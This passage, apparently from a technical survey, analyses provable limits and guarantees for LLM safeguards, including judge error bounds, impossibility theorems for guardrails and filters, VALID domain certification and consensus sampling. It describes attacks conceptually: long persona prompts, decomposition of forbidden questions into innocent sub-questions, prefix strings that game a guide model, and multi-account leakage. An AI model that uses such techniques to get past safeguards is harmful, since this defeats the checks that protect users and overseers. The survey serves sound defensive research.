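Nearly all these estimates depend on a judge, so the judge's error rate matters. The simplest way to bound that rate is to test the finished judge on labelled examples held out of training. When labelled examples are scarce, developers would prefer to train on all of them, but a judge's performance on its training data usually overstates its accuracy on new examples.

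PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual form of a generalisation guarantee, and "Bayes" refers to a prior, a weighting of all possible judges that developers fix before they see the data. The less weight the prior gave a judge, the looser the bound. AISI suggested using PAC-Bayes to bound the probability that a jailbreak succeeds. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies it to the judge instead of the model under attack.

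Their prior favours judges with short descriptions. They start from an existing safety model and train a small adjustment to it, then compress the adjustment into a string of b bits. The calculation resembles the correction for choosing among N sets of instructions, except that the 5% is not split equally. An adjustment of b bits receives a share of 2^(−b), and a suitable code ensures that the shares add up to at most 1. If the judge makes no mistakes on n training examples, its true error is then at most

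(b·ln 2 + ln 20)/n

with 95% confidence. For b = 80 and n = 792, this is about 7%. For an adjustment of a million bits, it exceeds 100% even with 300,000 examples, so it provides no information.

Real judges do make mistakes in training. If r̂ is the training error and r the true error, Lamb and colleagues' bound is equivalent to

r̂·ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂)·ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)) ≤ [b·ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/0.05)]/n

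whenever r is larger than r̂. The left side measures how surprising a training error of r̂ would be if the true error were r. Their smallest adjustment to Llama Guard 3 8B takes 80 bits, plus 11 to record the length of the string. With those 91 bits and a training error of 15%, the true error is at most 33.5% for 792 examples and 15.8% for 300,567.

The table shows their results for five judges on Egida (a set of jailbreak attempts) and BeaverTails (a much larger set of questions and answers). LoRA is a standard way of adjusting a model, and LoRA-GT is their most compact version of it.

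| Data | Examples | Adjustment | Test error (%) | Proved limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | LoRA | 8.7–11.2 | 100 |
| Egida | 792 | LoRA-GT | 14.3–20.4 | 36.0–39.5 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | LoRA | 14.0–14.6 | 100 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | LoRA-GT | 16.2–21.3 | 16.9–22.6 |

On BeaverTails, the proved limits are close to the measured errors, which is impressive for bounds computed from training data. On the jailbreaks, they are about twice as high. For comparison, a judge that guessed at random would have an error of 50%. The judges with useful certificates also make more mistakes than the standard ones. A developer who has enough examples to set some aside may do better with an ordinary test on held-out data. On Egida, bounds from held-out data became tighter once Lamb and colleagues set aside about 10% of the examples.

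### What a certified judge leaves open

If the judge is wrong on at most 17% of answers, the true share of harmful answers differs from the flagged share by at most 17 percentage points. This bound is far too loose for estimating rare failures. If none of ten thousand answers were flagged, the upper bound on the failure rate would ordinarily be 0.03%, but with this judge it is about 17%.

The error rate also combines missed attacks with false alarms. If 10% of answers are harmful, a judge that misses all of them and makes no other mistakes has an error rate of only 10%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* avoids this by bounding missed attacks separately, using only malicious examples.

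Lamb and colleagues' certificate applies to a fixed model, a fixed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a fixed distribution of user prompts. That distribution may consist entirely of jailbreaks, as Egida does, but for the certificate to hold, the jailbreaks the judge evaluates later must come from it too. An attacker has good reason to look for prompts that make the model misbehave in ways the judge doesn't flag. Recomputing the certificate for a new distribution takes only one pass over a labelled sample from it, but nobody has that sample before the attack.

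## Three proofs of what no safeguard can guarantee

Each guarantee so far leaves some attacks uncovered, such as those outside a perturbation set or from an untested source. Other researchers have tried to prove that such gaps are unavoidable. The three results below concern the model itself, the rules developers place around it, and fast filters in front of it. Each theorem covers less than its headline claim suggests.

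### A rare persona and a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly. Before any prompt arrives, the bad component has a small weight α:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

This works like a lottery held once, at the start of a text. With probability α the bad component writes the whole text, and otherwise the good one does. The opening sentences are then evidence about which component is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

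odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A prompt that is much more likely under the bad component therefore shifts the model's response towards that component. For example, an attacker might write several paragraphs in the voice of a boastful burglar, so that the most likely continuation is more text in that voice.

The natural logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) measures the evidence in nats. A sentence carries 0.5 nats if the bad component is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely to write it as the good component is. Suppose the odds of the bad component start at one in a million. Reaching even odds requires ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, nats of evidence, so it takes 28 sentences at 0.5 nats each. After 40 sentences, the odds are about 485 to 1 in favour of the bad component.

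Wolf and colleagues call their framework behaviour expectation bounds, because it bounds the average score of the model's next sentence on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Their main theorem has two conditions. The bad component's average score must be at most some negative number γ after every prompt. Its text must also carry more than β nats of evidence per additional sentence on average, however long the text already is. Some prompt of

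(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. In the example, with ε = 0.1, that is about 35 sentences.

An attacker can find such a prompt among n-sentence texts written by the bad component. These texts carry more than βn nats of evidence on average, so at least one carries that much and can serve as the prompt. If the evidence does not vary too much between texts, most long texts from the bad component work.

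Common defences only increase the length of the text an attacker needs. If the developer samples 100 responses and keeps the best, the bound rises by ln(100)/β, or about nine sentences in the example. The developer's instructions before the user's text raise the bound roughly in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

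### How realistic the two components are

Any model can be written as a mixture in many ways, so assuming a mixture rules out very little. The strong assumption is that the bad component keeps behaving badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one.

A positive probability of harm is not enough for the theorem to apply. For example, suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence harmful with probability one in a million, independently of the others. No prompt can make this model more likely to produce harm. If it had a component with weight α that wrote only harmful sentences, it would produce n harmful sentences in a row with probability at least α for every n. The actual probability is 10^(−6n), which soon falls below any fixed positive α, so the model has no such component. For the theorem to apply, the harm has to come from something like a persona, which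 persists once it has appeared.

Wolf and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract a bad component from a model, so they trained a copy to express a disagreeable personality and used it as a substitute. The copy's text carried about 20 nats of evidence per sentence. When they gave the original model increasingly long passages by the copy, its predictions approached the copy's. Its answers turned bad after about three sentences, as their fitted curve predicted. A standard prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

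The experiment shows that a persona can come to dominate a 2023 model's output within a few sentences. It is weaker evidence for the mixture, because other explanations of how models imitate their prompts would predict the same drift. A model can also adopt a disagreeable tone more easily than it can write usable burglary instructions, which require knowledge as well as willingness. The theorem covers only the next sentence, so it does not show that the model would write a long and accurate answer.

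The copy's text was also much easier to distinguish from the chat model's text than from text by the same model before chat training, with an estimated β about five times as large. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. Suppose training reduces α from one in a thousand to one in a million but raises β from 0.1 to 0.5. An attacker would then need only 28 sentences to reach even odds, down from about 70 before training.

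### Removing the component or limiting the prompt

If α is zero, the theorem no longer applies. Reducing α helps much less, because at 0.5 nats per sentence each thousandfold reduction adds only 14 sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. A prompt of 10,000 sentences would provide 5,000 nats, enough to overcome initial odds of one in 10^2171. Developers would have to remove the component almost completely, and they have no direct way to measure what remains.

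A limit on prompt length looks more practical, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might work in theory. If no sentence could carry more than 0.5 nats, a ten-sentence limit would keep the odds of the bad component below about one in 6,700. But β is a lower limit on the average evidence, so the theorem allows a single sentence to carry 14 nats. At the 20 nats per sentence estimated for Llama 2, one sentence would overcome odds of one in a million.

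The theorem therefore gives a length that is enough for an attack, but a safe limit requires a length below which every attack fails. To prove such a limit, developers would need an upper bound on the evidence in any sentence. The length limit would also have to cover the whole conversation, since an attacker can spread the text over several turns.

A filter could also help, because the prompt in the proof is a sample of the bad component's own writing and so contains a lot of bad text to detect. The theorem covers only the model, so it does not show that such a prompt would get past a filter.

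### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a broader claim about guardrails, the rules and programs that decide which prompts an AI system accepts. The paper adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. When the article appeared in a journal in 2026, NIST announced that, as a consequence, there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

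The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the shortest program that outputs a given text. A short program can output the letter "a" a million times, but a million letters chosen at random usually have no program much shorter than the text.

Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy blocks. Γ is infinite, because adding harmless sentences to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy should also block. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, let T be the statement

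"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

Suppose that a checker, a program that verifies proofs, accepts a proof of T for one of these prompts. Another program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first proof the checker accepts, and output the prompt that proof is about. This search program contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and some instructions of fixed length. If n is 1,000,000 and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits. Yet it would output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. So for large n the checker accepts no proof of T, even though T is true for infinitely many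 prompts.

### Why the theorem does not imply a jailbreak

This part of the argument works if the checker accepts only true statements and a program can list the blocked prompts. But Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow, because the policy already blocks every prompt in Γ, including x. The checker cannot prove how long the shortest program for x is, but a filter can block x without that information.

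The theorem can't imply that every filter can be evaded, because it also holds for a filter that refuses every prompt and so can't be evaded. For that filter, Γ contains all prompts, and there are still infinitely many unprovable truths about program length.

Vassilev defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones, but the proof never uses the first half of this definition. Requiring the filter to accept some prompts would not be enough to prove that evasion is always possible. For example, a railway company could allow 1,000 fixed questions about its timetable and block everything else. This filter is finite and somewhat useful, and an attacker can't get a harmful request past it. Such a proof would need to require the filter to accept a much wider range of harmless prompts.

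Vassilev also gives a more relevant example of a statement for the checker: "x is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable." If some true statements of this kind had no proof, a filter that blocked only prompts proven harmful would miss the prompts they describe, but a filter that allowed only prompts proven harmless would block them. The theorem does not show that such statements lack proofs, however. When a filter runs on x and blocks it, the record of that run is a proof that the filter blocks x.

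Vassilev has a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. In one of the proof's two cases, programs of at most n bits can output all the blocked prompts, so T is false for each of them. Vassilev counts this case as a success because the checker rejects T. But the theorem states that there is a true statement the checker cannot prove, and here T is false.

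If prompts have a maximum length and each has a correct label, a table listing every prompt with its label would in principle be a perfect filter. For the system with a million prompts, the table would have a million entries. For real systems it would be far too large to build, and someone would have to supply the labels. These are serious practical obstacles, but they don't come from Gödel's theorem.

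### Responses to the proof

No one seems to have published a criticism of the proof as of early December 2026. Trade press coverage, such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), largely repeated NIST's announcement.

One scholarly follow-up supports Vassilev and makes the gap easier to see. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, writes P(x) for the claim that a recorded interaction x complies with a policy, and K(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hasan proves that for large enough n, a verifier that proves only true statements can never prove

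P(x) and K(x) > n.

From this, Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every complex interaction that complies. But the obstacle is proving the claim about K(x), which a verifier of compliance does not have to do. Suppose a record complies if its first binary digit is 0. Half of all records then comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant records are plentiful. They include records of any complexity, and a verifier can certify each of them by reading one digit.

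Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. NIST lists three measures: red teams that keep looking for new attacks, frequent updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Defences have repeatedly failed against new attacks, and this is a better argument for the measures than the proof is.

### Agents that run programs

Logic limits what guardrails can guarantee for agents, systems in which a language model writes programs and a computer runs them. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one, such as a program that deletes the user's files. Predicting whether the agent is dangerous requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm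 can do this for every program.

Franco and Gershenson use a related argument to show that no algorithmic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. They define danger by what a program computes, so rewriting a dangerous program in different code doesn't make it safe.

Unlike Vassilev's theorem, this one requires the guardrail to be useful, but so strictly that blocking a single harmless program counts as a failure. It therefore does not rule out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. For example, the guardrail could allow only programs from a list that people have already shown to be safe. The agent would be less capable, but the theorem does not measure how much less.

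The limit also changes when the agent has bounded memory and running time, as every real agent does. An algorithm can then decide whether the agent is safe, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest such problems take impractically long to solve. Franco and Gershenson note that a finite table of correct answers must exist for inputs of bounded length, though no algorithm can produce such tables in general.

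### Models that no fast external filter can protect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on prompt filters that does concern evasion. They require the filter to accept nearly all prompts from a given source of innocent ones, which rules out a filter that refuses everything. The source must produce many different prompts, because a filter could memorise a short list.

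The filter must meet two further conditions. It has to run significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that otherwise the developer might as well replace the model with the filter, and would still have to ensure that the filter was safe. The filter must also work without full access to the model's weights and architecture, though its developers can send the model prompts and study the responses while training the filter.

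The theorem states that for every such source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output and no filter that meets the conditions can distinguish them from the innocent ones. The adversarial source also takes about as little computation to run as the innocent one, so the attacker does not need great resources.

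The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several constructions, but their security depends on unproved assumptions.

The theorem means that the filter must accept both kinds of prompt at almost the same rate. If it accepts 99% of the innocent prompts, it also accepts about 99% of the adversarial ones. A stricter filter that blocks 90% of the adversarial prompts would also block about 90% of the innocent ones.

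This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee for filters that abstain. That guarantee requires the correct rule to be in the class of filters the learner chooses from. In the new theorem's setting, no sufficiently fast filter can compute the correct rule, so a class of such filters doesn't contain it.

The theorem rules out a general method that takes any untrusted model and produces a fast external filter that makes the model safe. It proves only that some models have no such filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorem gives no reason to think that a particular chatbot has the same weakness, and a fast filter might work well for that chatbot.

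Ball and colleagues defend using a contrived model by noting that attackers in cryptography have sometimes exploited weaknesses that once looked artificial. They cite a 2016 attack on programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, in which the attacker stole more than $60 million. The precedent is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it does not show how common such models are.

They also prove limits for filters with much more computing time. These results assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret or by publishing a key that lets the attacker hide requests from everyone else. A related theorem covers output filters in settings where it is very hard to judge the harm of an answer.

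Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that they cannot be separated in some systems. It doesn't rule out training the model to refuse, monitors that read its internal activity while it processes a prompt, or filters that run for as long as the model does, though it doesn't show that any of these will work.

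### Comparing the three results

The table compares what the proofs establish. A usefulness requirement is a condition that the system must accept harmless prompts.

| Result | Systems covered | Resources | Usefulness requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour expectation bounds | Every model with a lasting, distinguishable bad component | The attacker needs a long enough prompt | None |
| Vassilev's theorem | Every checker that accepts only true statements | No limit on computing time | None |
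| Limit on fast filters | At least one model for every varied source of innocent prompts | The filter is faster than the model and lacks full access to its internals | The filter accepts nearly all innocent prompts |

A system that refuses everything shows why the last column matters. The theorem on fast filters explicitly excludes such a system. Behaviour expectation bounds don't need to exclude it, because a model that always refuses has no bad component and so doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Vassilev's theorem neither excludes the system nor has conditions that rule it out, so it applies even though nobody can jailbreak the system.

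The results also differ in how much they help an attacker. Wolf and colleagues give a method that worked on Llama 2, using a specially trained copy of the model in place of the bad component. Ball and colleagues give a fast way to generate attacks, but only against the model built for their proof. Vassilev's proof gives no way to construct an attack, which NIST presents as good news for defenders. The proof could not give one because the policy blocks every prompt in it.

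## Bounding what a model can say whatever the prompt

Domain certification limits the probability that a system will write a given forbidden text under every possible prompt. Unlike most of the guarantees so far, it needs no perturbation set, and the same limit applies whether the attacker uses a gibberish suffix, a paraphrase or a crime-novel framing.

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea for systems with a narrow job, such as a health service's chatbot that should not help with tax fraud. A model has an atomic certificate for a text y if

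M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x,

where M(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with exactly y. A domain certificate puts one limit, ε, on every text in a set F of forbidden texts. Nobody can list all of F, so in practice Emde and colleagues take a sample of off-topic texts and report the largest limit in the sample.

### How VALID works

The method, VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), combines a large, capable main model with a small guide model. Developers train the guide from scratch on text from the intended domain, and it never receives the user's prompt. Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model answers prompt x with y, and G(y) the probability that the guide generates y unprompted.

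The main model first proposes an answer y of N tokens. VALID accepts it if

log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN,

where k is a threshold in bits per token. If the answer fails this test, the main model proposes another. After T failures, VALID declines to answer.

Suppose the main model gives each token of a health answer a probability of 0.1, and the guide gives it 0.05. The ratio is 2 per token. For burglary instructions, the main model also gives each token 0.1, but the guide gives it only 0.01, so the ratio is 10. With k = 2, VALID allows a ratio of up to 2² = 4 per token, so it accepts the health answer and rejects the instructions. The threshold for a whole answer has to grow with its length because the ratio does. Over 20 tokens, the ratio for the health answer is 2^20, or about a million.

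To prove the bound, consider a single attempt. If y fails the test, VALID cannot return it. If y passes, the test itself ensures that L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), and L(y | x) is the probability that the main model proposes y. Either way, one attempt returns y with probability at most 2^(kN)·G(y). Adding up T attempts gives

M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side. It can influence only L, and the test caps L for every answer it accepts. If an attacker's prompt makes the burglary instructions very likely, VALID rejects them, so the best attack is a prompt that makes them only as likely as the test allows.

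For instructions of 20 tokens, G(y) is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. With k = 2 and T = 5, the limit is 5 × 2^40 × 10^−40, or about 5.5 × 10^−28. Allowing five attempts instead of one raises the limit fivefold, but raising k from 2 to 3 raises it about a millionfold. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.25 or more, the limit is above 1 and the certificate guarantees nothing.

VALID adapts a rule that Vyas, Kakade and Barak devised in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) to stop models from copying protected works. The rule compares a model with a "safe" model trained without the protected work. Its bound depends on the prompt in two ways. First, the safe model receives the prompt, so even the safe model copies the protected text when the prompt contains that text and a request to copy it. Second, the method samples until an answer passes, which multiplies the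 bound by 1/ν, where ν is the share of answers that pass, and an attacker can look for prompts that make ν tiny. VALID removes the first problem by using a guide that doesn't receive the prompt, and the second by capping the number of attempts at T. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a later related method, divides a fixed total allowance among the tokens of an answer, but its safe model also receives the prompt.

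### Tightness and refused answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID in three domains.

| Domain | Main model | Guide's parameters | Off-topic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | Film reviews and an old Bible, among others |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | The same, plus news on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Answers to non-medical questions |

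They set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic texts then had limits below 10^−10. A low limit means little alone, because any particular long text is improbable. Even the good health answer in the example has a probability of only 10^−20 under the main model. They therefore also divided the main model's probability for each text, given an ordinary prompt, by the certified limit. In the medical domain the median ratio was about 10^24, so the certificate does restrict a typical off-topic text.

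These texts came from existing datasets. The results varied more when the main model wrote the answers to the off-topic questions itself. At 10% false rejections, the median ratio was 10^33, but for a tenth of the answers it was 10^−8 or lower. With T = 1, an answer passes VALID's test exactly when its ratio is below 1, so at least one off-topic answer in ten passed. At 20% false rejections, fewer than one in ten did.

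Developers can also choose the guarantee first and then measure how many good answers are rejected. In the medical domain, VALID with one attempt had to reject 15% of good answers to meet a limit of 10^−5 on every off-topic text in the sample. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the false rejections at most thresholds but made the limit five times as high.

On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, the main model scored 73.4% without VALID. With VALID, Emde and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the main model chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10^−5 and to 47.7% with 10^−10. On medical questions from MMLU, the score was 37.1% with a limit of 1 and 14.1% with 10^−10. A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, since no probability exceeds 1, yet VALID still rejected many correct answers at that setting. This is probably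 because the guide was trained on PubMedQA and gives low probability to exam-style wording. The mismatch would be wider for a public chatbot, because patients don't write in the style of medical journals.

Using the guide alone would be safer but much less useful. In a toy character-sorting task, a model trained only on the target domain produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for a general model.

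### Many wordings of the same harm

For a system that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, Emde and colleagues recommend a limit of about 10^−9. But the limit applies to each text separately. If the sample contains 10,000 forbidden texts, each with a limit of 10^−9, their total probability could be as high as 10^−5 per request, or up to about 3,000 forbidden responses in a year of 315 million requests. The total for F could be higher still, because the sample is a tiny part of it.

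The limits can be added up in theory. Let G(F_N) be the probability that the guide writes any forbidden text of N tokens. Then VALID returns such a text with probability at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(F_N).

For N = 20, k = 2 and T = 5, the multiplier is about 5.5 × 10^12, so the total limit is below 1 only if the guide generates a forbidden text of this length less than once in 5.5 trillion tries. For 200 tokens, the multiplier is about 10^121. A good guide might meet the first condition, but sampling could hardly confirm a rate that low.

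A fixed threshold of K bits per answer, whatever its length, would avoid the growing multiplier. A lemma by Vyas and colleagues would then bound the total probability of any set F by T · 2^K · G(F). However, good answers in the example use one bit per token, so with K = 40, VALID would reject every good answer longer than 40 tokens. Developers have to choose between a useful limit on all wordings of a harm and a system that can give long answers.

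The certificate also depends on the guide giving harmful text a low probability. A small medical guide would probably give "take twenty tablets" about the same probability as "take two tablets", so a dangerous dose could pass. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID can keep a model on topic but probably can't align it. Because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, it also can't detect when a reply doesn't fit the question. It gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the user asked when tax reports are due or how often to shower.

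An attacker could also tell the main model to begin its answer with a string that raises the guide's probability for whatever follows. The theorem still holds for this text, but its limit may be far higher than for the same instructions without the string. A sample of ordinary off-topic texts would not include text that begins this way.

VALID suits a chatbot for train times much better than a general assistant. A general assistant's guide would have to learn from everything the assistant may discuss, including locksmithing and crime fiction, and would then give burglary instructions a fair amount of probability. Ball and colleagues' limit on fast prompt filters does not rule out a guide that separates such instructions from permitted topics, because VALID checks answers, not prompts, but nobody has built one.

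### Harm assembled from harmless answers

If a limit on the probability that a model produces a text y holds for every prompt, it also holds for prompts an attacker writes after seeing earlier answers. The probability that y appears at least once in m queries is therefore at most m times the limit. With a limit of 10^−9, an attacker who sends a million queries has at most a 0.1% chance of obtaining y.

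This does not help when the harm comes from combining answers. A burglar might ask how a common type of lock works, which tools locksmiths carry and when most families are out. Each answer is harmless on its own, and the guide for a home-security company's chatbot might well give all three a high probability.

If each answer may be up to 2^K times as likely as under the guide, a series of m answers may be up to 2^(mK) times as likely, an allowance of mK bits. With T attempts per answer, the allowance is m(K + log₂T) bits. For ten answers with K = 10 and T = 1, the series may be up to 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely as under the guide.

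Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that an attacker can exploit this growth. Suppose the main model has memorised a secret file of zeros and ones, and the guide tosses a coin. When a user asks for the digit at some position, the main model gives the right digit with probability 1 and the guide with probability 1/2. The ratio is 2, so a threshold of one bit allows the answer. The user can recover the whole file with one query per digit, although the guide contains no information about it.

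A lower threshold only slows this down. At a threshold of 0.1 bits per answer, the main model may give the right digit about 53.6% of the time. A majority vote over 4,500 queries per digit recovers a 1,000-digit file with at least 99% probability. Cohen proved the result for the copyright definition of Vyas and colleagues, but the same construction passes VALID's test when answers are one token long.

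### Limiting what a questioner learns

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose limiting how much information a questioner gains, rather than which texts a model writes. To show why, they built a decomposition attack in which a small model breaks a forbidden question into innocent-looking sub-questions, puts them to a larger model and combines the replies.

The experiments used 35 biology and 64 chemistry multiple-choice questions that a safety filter blocks when someone asks them directly. The larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, had filters on its inputs and outputs, and each attack used about six sub-questions. If the attacker's confidence in the correct option rises from p to p′, the attack scores p′·ln(p′/p). Going from 25% to 90% scores 1.15, while going from 0.1% to 0.9% scores 0.02 because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

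With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition scored an average of 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43 for an adapted PAIR jailbreak. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.59 and 0.28. Decomposition also scored higher on chemistry, although with Mistral the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.32). It triggered the filters less often in every comparison. Some of the gain may come from working through a problem in steps, because the baseline is the attacker's confidence before it asks any sub-questions. The experiment still shows that a system can leak forbidden knowledge even when every answer passes its filters.

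A guarantee against this needs a measure of how much the replies reveal in total. The usual measure is mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about a secret, measured in bits. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely secrets takes 10 bits. If each reply reveals at most b bits, regardless of what the questioner has already learned, then m replies reveal at most mb bits.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this into a minimum number of queries, assuming that replies are independent once the secret is fixed. To identify one of K equally likely secrets with a failure rate of at most δ, an attacker needs at least

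((1 − δ)·log₂K − 1) / b

queries. For a million possible secrets, a failure rate of 10% and 0.1 bits per reply, that is 170 queries.

The condition "whatever the questioner has already learned" is essential. Suppose one reply is a random digit and the next says whether the secret digit matches it. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the secret, but together they reveal whether it is that digit. Glukhov and colleagues drop the condition and instead add a term to mb for the dependence between replies. They also replace mutual information with a measure that counts only changes in belief about forbidden answers.

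The theorem is false with this measure. Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and only A is forbidden. The system replies 0 or 1 at random if A is true, always 0 if B is true and always 1 if C is true. After one reply, the probability of A is still 1/2, so b is zero. The replies are independent once the truth is fixed, so the extra term is zero too, and the theorem implies that two replies reveal nothing about A. But if the two replies differ, A must be true. The proof treats a sum over the forbidden answers as if it covered all answers. The bound is correct with ordinary mutual information, which covers all answers.

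### The cost in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that enforces a limit of b bits per reply. It gives the real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where t is b divided by the most that any single answer could reveal. Suppose that maximum is 2 bits, and the developer wants 100 replies to reveal at most 1 bit in total. Then b is 0.01 and t is 0.005, so wherever the defence applies, the system answers one question in 200 on average. Developers could apply it only to risky questions, but decomposition works because the sub-questions don't look risky. They would also need to know the most that any answer could reveal to any questioner, which nobody can compute for a real model.

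A second theorem covers every defence that limits leakage, not just random silence. Under such a defence, a legitimate user who wants the same information as an attacker, such as an apprentice locksmith who wants to know what a burglar does, can learn at most b bits per reply. Users can learn more only if the forbidden knowledge would not settle their question, or if the replies point towards permitted answers.

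Hiding signals other than the answer, such as token probabilities, affects ordinary users less than hiding answers. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models to extract hidden instructions, elicit harmful answers or recover deleted text. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. The paper compares these counts with a simpler formula, log₂(1/δ)/b, which is not a valid minimum for yes-or-no secrets. For an error rate of 0.1%, it gives a minimum of ten queries even when a single reply reveals the secret. The drop in queries doesn't depend on that formula, and it is a good reason to withhold token probabilities.

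Any limit on total leakage also requires the service to know which queries come from the same person. An attacker with 20 accounts, each limited to one bit, could learn up to 20 bits, about enough to identify one secret among a million. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines the case where the service cannot link the accounts. If ordinary users make similar requests from new accounts that look like the attacker's, the service has to treat them and the attacker alike, so any increase in protection blocks more harmless requests.

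## Sampling only what several models agree on

VALID depends on one guide model that developers have to trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead uses a group of models, some of which may be unsafe, and nobody has to know which. The system releases an answer only if enough of the models could plausibly have written it, and otherwise abstains.

The method is mainly for harms that inspection may miss, such as a secret message hidden in the wording of ordinary text or a security flaw planted in code. It therefore never examines the content of an answer.

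### The algorithm

Developers choose k models, the number s of them that they assume to be safe, and a limit of R rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one of the k models at random and has it write an answer y to the prompt. It then computes the probability of y under every model, and releases y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

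This ratio is at most 1, because the s smallest numbers can't have a higher average than the whole list. If the algorithm does not release y, it starts a new round. After R rounds without a release, it abstains.

Let k = 3 and s = 2, and suppose the three models assign an answer probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.3. The two smallest average 0, so the algorithm never releases this answer, even when the third model generates it. If all three models assign an answer a probability of 0.2, the ratio is 0.2/0.2 = 1, and the algorithm releases the answer whenever a model generates it. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the ratio is 0.15/0.3, or one half.

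A randomly picked model proposes y with a probability equal to the average of all k probabilities, and multiplying by the ratio cancels that average. One round therefore releases y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest. In the last example this is 0.15, and it would still be 0.15 if the third model raised its probability from 0.6 to 0.8. An unsafe model can propose a harmful answer more often without making its release more likely.

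Vyas and colleagues had used a version with s = 1 for copyright. They split the training data so that each protected work was in only one half, and trained a model on each half. The combined system generates each answer in proportion to the smaller of the probabilities that the two models assign to it. If each model copies a different protected work half the time, the combined system copies neither work.

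### The safety theorem

Let U be any set of answers, such as all usable burglary instructions, and let p_i(U) be the probability that model i's answer to the prompt is in U. The theorem states that

Pr[the system releases an answer in U] ≤ R · (average of p_i(U) over the s safest models),

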